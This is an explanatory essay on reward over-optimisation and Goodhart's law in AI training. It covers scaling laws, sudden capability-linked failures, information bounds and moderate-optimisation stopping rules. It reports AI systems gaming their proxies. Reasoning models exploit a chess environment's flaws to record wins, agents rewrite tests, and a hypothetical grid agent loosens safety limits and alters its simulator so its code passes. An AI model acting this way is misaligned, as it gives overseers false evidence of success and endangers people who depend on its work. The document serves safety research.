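An invented example shows how optimisation can go from safe to harmful as it increases. In it, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit with a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −10. For every other candidate, the proxy score equals the true value, which follows a standard normal distribution.

Under best-of-n selection, an exploit wins whenever there is at least one among the n candidates. The chance that there is none is 0.999ⁿ, so

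average true value = 0.999ⁿ × (average highest of n normal draws) − 10 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ)

| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking an exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| 250 | 22% | 24 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 64 | −5.1 |

True value peaks at about 35 candidates. Beyond that, adding candidates only slightly improves the best one that doesn't exploit the proxy, because the highest of n normal draws rises very slowly with n, while the chance of an exploit keeps growing almost in proportion to n. At around 250 candidates the benefit is gone, and at 1,000 the agent does serious harm. Someone who watched only the proxy score would see steady improvement throughout.

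The position of the peak depends on how rare the exploits are. If they make up one candidate in 100, true value peaks at only 0.6, when the agent compares five candidates. If they make up one in a million, true value peaks at about 3.7, when the agent compares about 17,000. So choosing the best of 100 is far too aggressive in the first case and very cautious in the second, although the method and the KL divergence formula are the same.

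This result barely depends on exploits scoring 100. If they scored 5, they would still beat nearly every honest candidate at these values of n, and the true values would be much the same. A designer therefore can't rely on absurdly high scores to reveal exploits.

### Measuring over-optimisation in language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI in 2022. The true objective in such an experiment is what people prefer, but collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve is very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used it to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs to serve as proxies. The proxies had between 3 million and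 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the curve was

gold score = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at the start, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults catch up. Both numbers depend on the proxy. With a little calculus, we can find where the optimisation should have stopped. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gold score is back at its starting level when d is twice that, which means four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. If these curves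 are right, the gold score has a broad top, and someone who overshoots the peak a little loses only a little. (The formula for reinforcement learning doesn't hold for very small d, where it would make the gold score rise infinitely fast.)

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after looking at results for up to 1,000 candidates, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

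As the number of parameters in the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of that number, so the gold score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size hardly beat chance. The size of the language model being optimised mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy score and gold score was nearly the same.

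They also calculated what would happen if developers replaced the proxy with a freshly trained one at regular intervals. For simplicity, they assumed that every new proxy is as good as the last and that distances from each round add up. Under these assumptions, k rounds of training add βd log k to the gold score. By our arithmetic, this makes both the best distance and the peak score k times as large. Gao and colleagues note that this can't continue for ever, but it suggests that the amount of optimisation a proxy can stand depends heavily on whether developers keep it up to date.

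The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model, whose scores were the true objective only by definition and which had faults of its own. A person who labels answers may choose those that merely look good. In one well-known case, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to position itself where it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out this second source of error, the gap between the labels and what people want. Their curves therefore show how much optimisation a copy of a reward model can stand, and a proxy for human values would presumably stand less.

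### What later work has changed

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that over-optimisation still occurs, even without a separate scorer to exploit. Quality, as judged by the language model GPT-4, showed the same rise and fall, and the reinforcement learning formula above fitted it well. The formula's error was roughly half that of a curve quadratic in KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the result is weak evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for the length of answers, a known weakness of such training, did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

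A more substantial revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which true values are independent and normal and the designer learns about them only through M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true value is roughly proportional to

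√(the smaller of K and log M)

The two quantities in the formula, K and log M, limit the gain separately. K limits it because a small departure from the base distribution can shift the average only slightly. Log M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The designer knows nothing about any other answer, so choosing one brings no expected gain. They can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the highest of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log M.

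The rule implies that developers should raise the limit on KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. To double the limit, they would have to square the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. To double the gain, they would have to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 1,000 to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the rule, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score reached. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, √log M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, log M for 99.0 per cent, and √M for only 80 per cent. When the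 labels contained errors, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish very steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root.

Their theory also implies that over-optimisation does not occur when the proxy equals the average true value of an answer given everything the comparisons reveal. Raising such a proxy raises expected true value by the same amount, so a designer could optimise it as hard as they liked and expected true value might level off but would never fall. The fall must come from proxies that give high scores to unfamiliar answers when the data support only average ones. But no known training method makes a reward model reliable in that way for every answer a strong search might find. Like the earlier experiment, this one used a gold model in place of people, so it leaves out the errors people make in judging.

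### Sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where a careful developer could not have stopped in time by watching the true score level off, although the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues suggest this is possible. They trained agents in simulations of traffic control, a city's response to COVID and insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and in the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these environments, each paired with a true reward they could also calculate. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and compared the proxy and true rewards.

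For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, along with a change in behaviour. One traffic agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true objective was to keep the average journey short, and the proxy was the average speed of the cars. Agents with small networks merged their cars into the traffic and slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined. The cars already on the motorway far outnumbered the stopped ones and could drive without slowing down, so the average speed rose while the passengers in the stopped cars waited.

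In most of these cases the proxy and true reward remained positively correlated, even in the behaviour of the fully trained agents, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show a similar problem in a toy recommender system. The system adjusts its recommendations to the user's stated wishes, but these drift towards what the user has already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, proxy and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true score of 986, when the best available was 56,539.

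The kind of flaw seems to have mattered, though nine proxies provide only weak evidence. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that counted the right things with the wrong weights. It fell for three of the four that measured the wrong thing or left something out, and for the one that monitored only part of the road.

The traffic result is a clear case of a proxy going wrong, but whether the insulin and COVID results count as failures depends on whose values one takes to be the true ones. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the "true" objective was the expected cost of treatment for a patient who couldn't afford the safest plan. More capable agents lowered the risk but used more insulin, which many people would call a success. The COVID agent "failed" because it imposed restrictions early, before the public could see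 why. This kept both infections and restrictions low but was politically damaging.

Larger networks caused more trouble in these simulations but hardly any in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, probably because the two experiments varied different things. The language models started from human demonstrations and moved a measured distance away from them, so a larger model did not search further. The agents in the simulations had no such starting point, and a larger network could find strategies that a smaller one could not represent. A wider range of available strategies can be just as dangerous as moving far from the starting point, which is what KL divergence measures.

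Pan and colleagues found that other ways of strengthening an agent had different effects. Giving the traffic agent finer control over its cars lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In Riverraid, larger networks trained on one proxy did not lower the true reward, but longer training on that proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. A developer who had tested only larger networks would have thought that proxy was safe.

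### When the proxy is a test

These experiments are several years old, and the agents in them were weak by present standards. Training has also changed, and developers now reward language models for passing automatic checks as well as for scoring well on human approval. These checks might run the tests for a piece of software or compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer. They may seem harder to cheat, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't.

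Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the same weakness remains because a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it. A valid derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning get the same score, so training doesn't favour the derivation. A model that can act on its surroundings may also find ways to alter the check itself, for instance by rewriting the tests. The survey's general explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis, is that training combines many human requirements into one score, and strong optimisation then finds bad behaviours that score as well as good ones.

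The hypothesis is more a way of organising known failures than a measurement of how common they are, but models have behaved this way in experiments. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. After working out that the program was too strong to beat legally, the models often exploited flaws in the chess environment to record a win.

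An example shows why that last condition is important. Suppose a model finds a way to cheat a test in one attempt in 1,000, and training rewards every attempt that passes. If half of its attempts solve the problem honestly, only 0.2 per cent of the rewarded attempts are cheats. If one honest attempt in 100 succeeds, the share rises to 9 per cent. If only one in 10,000 succeeds, it is 91 per cent, and if the problem has no honest solution, every rewarded attempt is a cheat. The test and the model's tendency to cheat are the same in each case, and only the supply of good options changes. A moderate optimiser that works well on ordinary tasks could therefore learn mostly to cheat when developers give it tasks near or beyond the limit of its ability.

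### Can anyone fix a safe amount in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, because that would require knowing the true objective and the tail of the error distribution. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, which they could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's size.

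The claim is a little too strong. Gao and colleagues did predict the effect of much stronger selection from the effect of weaker selection. They could do so because they had a fixed proxy, a fixed language model and a gold score they could look up as often as they wanted. Developers can partly imitate this by paying people to judge outputs carefully at several low selection strengths and extrapolating. For a routine task with a stable range of answers, such as summarising articles, that may well be enough to choose a sensible limit on selection.

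But the method works only if the failures that matter are common enough to appear in the sample. In the invented example, a designer who carefully examined 1,000 ordinary candidates would have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no exploit. They would need about 3,000 candidates for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, or about 3 million if exploits occurred once in a million. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are even harder to detect, because below a certain network size the agents' behaviour contained no sign of them, however large the sample.

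A limit also applies only to the options on which developers have tested it. If they give the agent a new tool, more time or a harder task, they change which exploits it can reach and how many honest successes compete with them. A limit that was safe before may then be past the peak, even though the proxy and the strength of selection haven't changed. The data rule of Aouad and colleagues can help developers decide how much to raise a limit as preference data grow, but their model contains no hidden exploits, so developers can't use it to work out how much room to leave for them.

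No fixed number of candidates or nats counts as moderate for every system, because it depends on the proxy, the available options and how bad the worst options are. A bad enough worst option can outweigh the other factors. If the exploit in the example had a true value of −1,000 instead of −10, a single random draw would have an average true value of −1, the draw with the higher proxy score out of two would average about −1.4, and every further candidate would lower the average, so it would be best not to optimise at all.

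## Does a more complicated proxy remove the danger?

The safe amount of optimisation depends on the proxy, so developers could try to raise that amount by building a better proxy, as Gao and colleagues did when they enlarged their reward models.

A proxy can be made richer by covering more features, weighting them more accurately, or using the right *functional form*, meaning how features combine and how much each extra unit of a feature adds. The functional form often determines whether a small error stays small, though most people would check the features and weights first.

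### Features, weights and form

Suppose an agent divides ten units of resources between two features, x and y, and the true objective is √x + √y. Both features have diminishing returns. The first unit spent on x adds 1 to the objective and the tenth adds only 0.16. The best split is five units each, which is worth 4.47. The table shows what the agent does when it maximises various proxies.

| Proxy | Units to x | Units to y | True value |
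|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| x + 0.99y | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
| √x + 0.1√y | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| √x + √y | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |

The proxy x + 0.99y includes both features and weights them almost equally, as the true objective does. But a unit of x always scores slightly more than a unit of y, so the agent gives everything to x. y then ends at its minimum, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved it would if the proxy left y out. The proxy √x + 0.5√y undervalues y by half, but optimising it still achieves 95 per cent of the best result, because each extra unit of x scores less than the last, until a unit of y scores more.

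In this example, even moderate optimisation of the linear proxy is worse than none. An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of splits, ranked by x + 0.99y, gets 3.75 on average, while one that picks at random from all possible splits gets 4.22.

The harm also depends on the form of the true objective. Giving everything to x would leave nothing of value if people valued the product xy, as in the example of happiness and beauty, but it would lose nothing if they valued x + y.

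In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square. It assigns a 50.1 per cent chance to people wanting it on the left and 49.9 per cent to their wanting it on the right. If every turn on the correct square is worth the same, its best policy is to stay on the left for ever. Armstrong argues that this is not a mistake. Before anyone knew which possibility would turn out more likely, even a person who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to the same rule, since walking back and forth wastes turns.

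Armstrong then adds very mild diminishing returns, so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). The robot now keeps returning to both squares for ever, however unlikely one of the two possibilities is. He thinks people fear Goodhart's law because they sense that their own values have diminishing returns, while the proxies they write down are linear.

Good compromises also reduce the danger. Suppose a third square is worth 0.7 per turn if people want the robot on the left and 0.5 if they want it on the right. Its expected value is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise even with linear returns. Armstrong expects the worst results when the possible values are directly opposed, because any compromise is then only a mixture of the two extremes.

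Diminishing returns help even when designers don't know which features matter. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, an agent has 1,000 units to spend on 1,005 features, and spending s units on a feature raises it to √s. People care about five known features and about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent can't tell which 100. If the proxy counts only the known features, the agent spends 200 units on each and nothing on the rest. By our arithmetic, the 105 features people care about add up to 71. If the proxy also gives each uncertain feature a tenth of the weight of a known one, the agent spends something on every feature and the total rises to 122. An agent that knew which 100 mattered could reach 324.

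The same post then makes some of the uncertain features take forty times as many resources to raise. An agent that maximises the expected average almost abandons these features. An agent that maximises the expected *lowest* value among the features people care about doesn't neglect them, provided there are enough of them that people almost certainly care about at least one. The post leaves open where the list of candidate features would come from.

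*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* sorts features into those whose value is roughly proportional to their amount, those that are necessary (such as the existence of conscious minds), and those that are disastrous if they go wrong (such as suffering). Misjudging how many features in a category matter tends to do little harm because it only rescales part of the score, but putting a feature in the wrong category can be ruinous. For example, an agent that treats conscious minds as one good among many may give them up for more of something else.

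Cross and colleagues worked out how badly a proxy can fail when it includes every feature and rises with each of them. In their restaurant example, some proxies that reward both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction still lead the agent to buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. In general, the agent ends at a point where no feature can rise without another falling, and for each such point there is a proxy that leads to it. The worst case is therefore whichever of these points people like least. In the ten-unit example that point is worth 3.16, so a proxy that rises with both features can't do worse. Including every feature prevents pure waste but not domination. The proof shows that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one.

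### How much information does a safe proxy need?

Designers who can't write down the right form might try to learn it from data. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy calculate how much information that would take. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Both the proxy and the true objective are *consequentialist*, meaning they score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

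Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the expected result when a very capable agent maximises an objective chosen without any such information. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the whole world for no purpose that anyone cares about. They have in mind cases where the primordial value is near zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the contemporary value is much higher.

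A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between the two baselines. If the threshold is at the top of that range, any result worse than leaving the agent idle is a catastrophe, but if it is near the bottom, only a result close to a proxy-dominated outcome counts.

Their main theorem states that a maximiser can reach the threshold only if

information in the proxy ≥ (1/a) × D(t‖b)

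The left side is the *mutual information* between the proxy and the true objective, the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true objective. Designers must supply at least that many bits, whether as code, written principles or records of human choices.

On the right, t is the safety threshold, and b is the primordial term, which is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability t and one with probability b:

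D(t‖b) = t log(t/b) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − b))

It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The last quantity, a, is *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. The theorem uses the value for the most attainable outcome.

Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case that shows where the two factors come from, and we can illustrate it with numbers. Suppose each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being safe, independently of the others, and the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. The environment makes exactly one group attainable, and the designers don't know which. The agent takes the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For the agent to end safely half of the time, the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in half of the million groups.

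A proxy without any information would get one favourite in 1,000 right. Getting half the favourites right takes about 4 bits per group. Picking out one outcome in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so doing it for half the groups takes an average of 5 bits per group. The designers need 1 bit less per group because it doesn't matter which groups fail. Information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the total is about 4 million bits.

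### Is that a lot?

Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than many digital photographs. Collecting that much information from human judgements is harder, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit. Designers would need at least four million comparisons, about 13 times as many as in the largest data set that Aouad and colleagues used. That would be expensive but possible, and written text also provides information about what people value.

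The requirement becomes prohibitive only with much more extreme numbers. The rarity of safe outcomes affects it logarithmically, so the primordial term would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 4 × 10²⁴ to raise the requirement tenfold. Attainability has a much stronger effect. If the most attainable outcome had a one-in-a-trillion chance instead of one in a million, the proxy would need half a terabyte.

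Marklund and colleagues believe real cases are extreme enough. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The designers could correct either fault once they noticed it, but there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

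An outcome in this example is the complete record of the agent's future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such record might take terabytes. Each record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designers would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of safe records. Specifying that plan would take millions or billions of terabytes.

This estimate relies on the size of a record, but the theorem depends on how rare safe records are. If one in every 1,000 records is safe, a safe one is easy to pick, even if each record is a terabyte long. Picking a safe record requires a terabyte of information only if about one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion is safe. Safe records may be that rare, since almost every possible terabyte of data is gibberish and very little describes a working power grid. But a short rule could exclude nearly all of the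 gibberish, and the theorem does not allow for such rules.

### The independence assumption

This argument assumes that the true scores of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. But almost everything people know about their values is a generalisation across similar outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version. They sort outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell share a true score, and scores are independent across cells. The requirement has the same form, except that attainability is now the agent's chance of reaching any outcome in a cell. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, where the agent can produce either every outcome in a cell or none of them, the cell is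 no more attainable than a single outcome in it.

This is hard to accept for broad cells. One such cell might contain every record in which the grid works normally for a year. A capable agent could nearly always produce one of these records, even though producing any particular one is almost impossible. The cell's attainability is therefore near 1, and the same formula gives a requirement of 4 bits instead of 4 million. Because the theorem uses the most attainable cell, a single cell like this is enough to make the requirement trivial.

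A trivial requirement means only that this proof no longer rules out a safe proxy. Somebody would still have to define "works normally" in a way that a very capable agent couldn't exploit.

### Do learned models of human judgement escape?

Reward models do generalise, since the proxies in the experiments of Gao and colleagues improved answers that no one had labelled. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) states a precise condition for this kind of learning. If the candidate reward functions can fit every possible pattern of preferences across a collection of answer pairs, then a preference on one pair gives no information about the others. The paper proves that learning is impossible if there is no limit to the size of such collections. A learner could then do no better than a coin toss on pairs it hadn't seen.

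Independent scores over infinitely many outcomes are a case of this kind, so Marklund and colleagues come close to assuming that nobody can learn human values from examples. Human values surely have more structure than that. It's less clear that reward models learn the right structure, and if they learn the wrong one, they will repeat the same error everywhere.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe one such error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, a good assistant would cook vegetables more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it would look for healthier ice cream. A common method of reward learning assumes that people choose according to what they get immediately, but they also consider what will follow. The paper proves that if people compare single steps, then even with unlimited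 data the method learns how promising a situation is instead of how good it is in itself.

In their example of the consequences, the starting state is worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step is worth −1 and the goal is valuable. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the start and usually waits a long time for its next chance. If the goal is worth 100 and the average wait is 100 turns, an agent that keeps repeating this cycle earns about 0.97 per turn on the true objective. But if the proxy gives the intermediate step a score of 1, which is 1 per cent of the goal's score, then by our arithmetic the agent does slightly better on the proxy by staying at that step for ever. It then earns −1 per turn on the true objective, the worst possible average.

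The example is artificial, and its designers leave a more general theorem to later work, but it shows that more data can't correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. A larger reward model also can't recover information that people never gave. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) treats feedback as a channel with limited capacity, in which people compress their values into judgements and then express those judgements as labels. It derives a minimum error that more labels can't reduce.

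### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also make a proxy more complicated by combining several reward models into an *ensemble*, hoping that an exploit that works on one model won't work on the others. The simplest ensemble averages the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presents more conservative rules, which either use only the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises earlier experiments as showing that such rules can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when the labels contain errors.

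*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, both for training language models and for selecting among finished answers. Optimising against one reward model may not improve the score from another that learned from the same data, so part of what each model rewards is arbitrary. Ensembles cancelled some of this and did better than single models. They worked better when their members differed from the start of *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the final tuning. But some exploits worked against even the most varied ensembles, because every member made the same mistake.

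Shared mistakes limit how much an ensemble can help. In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit. Suppose that nine exploits in ten fool only some members of an ensemble. If the ensemble uses the lowest score, only one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that still gets through. By our calculation, the best number of candidates to compare rises from about 35 to about 250, and the average true value at that number rises from 1.7 to 2.5. The ensemble allows more optimisation, but the agent still has to stop at a certain point.

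Ensemble members are likely to share mistakes when they learn from the same labels, and all of them have to guess about answers unlike any in the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) concludes that without further information about such answers, ensembles reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Every member also needs computing power, which costs money. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews cheaper designs, including one whose members share everything except their last layer. A comparison it cites found this design less effective than giving each member its own small set of extra parameters, which fits the pattern that ensembles help more when their members have less in common.

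### Goldilocks' Law

The information requirement applies to a maximiser. For an agent that optimises only moderately, Marklund and colleagues prove a much more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a base distribution P₀, spread evenly over the policies that look best without any information. It then chooses a new distribution P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P‖P₀)

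The number λ sets the optimisation strength. At λ = 0 the agent keeps to the base distribution. As λ grows, its proxy score rises, and so does its KL divergence from the base distribution. The solution multiplies each policy's base probability by e^(λ × its proxy score) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

According to the theorem, for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget lets the agent do better than the contemporary value at some strength λ above zero. The only condition is that some base policies are, at least sometimes, better than others. To prove it, Marklund and colleagues scale down the true objective and add independent random noise, so that the resulting proxy carries very little information. The proxy is almost all noise but slightly favours better policies. The expected true value therefore rises as λ increases from 0, at an initial rate proportional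 to how much the base policies vary in true value.

The same calculation works for any proxy. The initial rate is the covariance between proxy score and true value across the base distribution. A little optimisation of this kind therefore helps if better ordinary policies tend to get higher scores, and does harm if they tend to get lower ones. Designers can check this on a sample of ordinary behaviour if they can judge its true value.

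The theorem doesn't give the optimisation strength at which to stop. Suppose half of the base policies score 0 on both true value and the proxy, 49.9 per cent score 1 on both, and the remaining 0.1 per cent are exploits with a true value of −1. The table shows the average true value for two choices of the exploits' proxy score.

| Strength (λ) | Exploits score 3 | Exploits score 6 |
|---|---|---|
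| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| 2.5 | 0.51 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −0.71 | −1.00 |

In both cases a small amount of optimisation helps, as expected from the theorem. But a strength of 1.5 is about the best choice in the first case and disastrous in the second. With best-of-n selection, an exploit's exact score hardly mattered, because only the ranking counts. Here the score is an exponent, so a designer can't tell how much optimisation is safe without knowing how high exploits can score.

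It's also uncertain how far this applies to today's language models. Developers typically train these models for a limited time, then freeze their parameters before release. A frozen model doesn't explicitly maximise a score while it works, although it may behave as if it did. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective that current development methods produce, but a finished model may not pursue the objective used to train it. They leave open when frozen systems are safe, and whether an agent that keeps learning people's preferences as it acts could avoid the problem.

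## How close to human values must the proxy be?

Designers who can't supply the true objective must use an imperfect proxy, so they need to know how much error is too much. The answer depends on how they measure the error. Even a maximiser can safely use a proxy that is nearly right about every outcome, but one that is nearly right only on average may be safe for an agent that optimises moderately and disastrous for a maximiser.

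### Small errors everywhere

Suppose the proxy score U and the true value V differ by at most e for every outcome the agent could bring about. Then a maximiser loses at most 2e compared with the best available outcome. To prove this, let b be the best outcome on the true objective and m the outcome that the maximiser picks. Then

V(m) ≥ U(m) − e ≥ U(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The first step holds because the proxy overrates m by at most e. The second holds because the maximiser chose m, so m scores at least as high as b on the proxy. The third holds because the proxy underrates b by at most e. The loss reaches 2e only if the proxy overrates m by e and underrates b by e.

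On the invented scale where today's world scores 100 and the best attainable future scores 10,000, a maximiser whose proxy is never wrong by more than 50 points will produce a future worth at least 9,900. The bound holds however many options there are and however cleverly the agent searches them.

If the proxy is never off by more than e, moderation weakens the guarantee about true value. An agent that raises the average proxy score by g raises the average true value by at least g − 2e. If e is 50, an agent that gains 500 on the proxy raises the true value by at least 400, but one that stops after gaining 60 might lower it by as much as 40. Moderate optimisation protects people from large errors in rare places, which this proxy doesn't have.

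The bound has to cover whole outcomes, though. If it covers each moment separately, the agent can lose up to 2e at every step, and even a small e may be ruinous. In the earlier example from Marklund and colleagues, the proxy's only mistake was an error of 2 on one unpleasant step, while the goal was worth 100. The maximiser stayed at that step for ever and lost 1.97 per turn, the most it could lose.

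### Small errors on average

Developers who train a proxy on data rarely know its largest error. They can measure its average error on new examples similar to the training data.

Suppose correct scores range from 0 to 100, and a proxy scores 999,999 of a million equally common situations correctly but overrates the last one by 1,000. Its average error is 0.001, but a maximiser that can choose among these situations will pick the overrated one, where the error is a million times the average. We could make that situation rarer and its error larger without changing the average, so however small the average error is, it does not limit how much a maximiser can lose. Situations that never appear in the test add a further risk, because the average does not cover them.

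A small average error gives a moderate optimiser some protection. If optimisation makes no outcome more than k times as likely as before, the average size of the error grows at most k-fold. Best-of-10 selection makes no output more than ten times as likely, so an average error of 0.001 can grow to at most 0.01. Under best-of-a-million selection, the same error can grow to nearly 1,000. The proxy is accurate enough for best-of-10 selection but possibly far too inaccurate for best-of-a-million. This reasoning works only if the developers measured the error on the same base distribution that the agent selects from.

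### The angle between two objectives

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two objectives as an angle. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and takes one of several actions in each. Each pair of state and action has a reward, and later rewards count for less. They also record how often the agent takes each action in each state, again counting later occasions for less.

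This list of frequencies is a point in a space with one dimension for each pair. The agent's expected total reward is each pair's frequency multiplied by its reward, summed over all pairs. A reward function is therefore a direction in this space, and the expected reward rises as the point moves further in that direction. The points the agent can reach form a solid with flat faces.

The distance between the proxy and the true objective is the angle between their directions, after removing any part of either that the agent's behaviour can't affect. If the angle is zero, the two rank every possible way of behaving identically. If it is 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction doesn't change the true reward.

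True reward can rise and then fall, as it does for a walker who wants to get as far north-east as possible but is told only to go north. The angle between the two directions is 45 degrees. In open country, each metre north takes the walker 0.71 metres further north-east. Then the walker reaches a long wall that runs 60 degrees west of north. Each metre along the wall takes the walker half a metre further north but loses 0.26 metres of progress north-east. If the wall ran only 30 degrees west of north, following it would take the walker further in both directions.

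An agent that starts inside the solid and climbs the proxy as steeply as possible must at first improve the true reward, provided the angle is below 90 degrees. It cannot pass through the faces of the solid, so it has to turn each time it reaches one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour never increases along this route. The agent therefore follows the proxy's original direction less and less closely, and becomes more likely to move away from the true objective.

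### When to stop, and what stopping costs

The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose designers know only that the angle is at most θ. The agent should stop as soon as the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour falls below

sin θ × (the gain per unit in open space)

For a 45-degree angle, the threshold is 0.71 of the original rate. The walker should stop at the first wall, where the rate is 0.5, but continue along the second, where it is 0.87. Continuing would lower at least one possible true objective within the angle if the rate is below the threshold, and none if it is above. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of gain declines along its route, stopping when the rate falls below the threshold gives the best worst-case result on that route.

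The closer the proxy is to human values, the longer the agent can continue optimising it. If the two objectives are 10 degrees apart, the agent can continue until its rate of gain on the proxy falls to 17 per cent of the original rate, and at 30 degrees until it falls to half. How much optimisation counts as moderate therefore depends on how far apart the objectives are, and the agent can detect the limit from its slowing progress on the proxy.

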